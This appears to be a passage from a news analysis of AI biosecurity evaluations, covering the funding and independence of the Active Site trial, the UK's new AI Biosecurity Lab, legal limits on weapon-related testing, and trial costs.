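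Studies from outside the AI companies may still have ties to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading AI developers, helped fund the Active Site trial, as did Sentinel Bio, the non-profit that supports DNA screening. Each had a representative on the trial's advisory board. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it, and the researchers registered their main outcome before the trial began, which made it harder to choose a more convenient one afterwards. Zhang has worked at OpenAI since June 2026, after the study he led at Scale AI was published.

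In October 2026 the United Kingdom set up an AI Biosecurity Lab, the first of its kind in the world, according to Hindustan Times. The lab aims to use AI to speed up research on diseases, medicines and vaccines, and to make sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million. Google DeepMind will work closely with the lab on research and plans to offer trusted access to its models.

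If the companies pay the full amount, two thirds of the money will come from firms whose models the lab has reason to examine. Their involvement can help the lab get unreleased models, without which it would always be testing old ones. But the lab's findings would be easier to trust if it registered its trials in advance and could publish unwelcome results without the companies' permission.

Governments may have to take part in these tests. Making components of a biological weapon to show that an AI model helps people build one would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, Hindustan Times reports. A Microsoft team designed altered DNA sequences on a computer to check whether DNA suppliers' screening would detect them. It made none of the sequences after a warning that others might interpret doing so as pursuing weapons. Researchers therefore have to work with harmless substitutes,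 and a government is better placed than a company to decide how closely a substitute may safely resemble the real thing.

Righetti thinks money is a smaller obstacle than the shortage of people who can run such studies well. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for another set of biology questions. Righetti proposes about two trials a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker tests still predict anything. He also wants researchers to start designing studies of trained teams working on new problems. These are harder to recruit for, and harder to score because nobody knows the right answer in advance.
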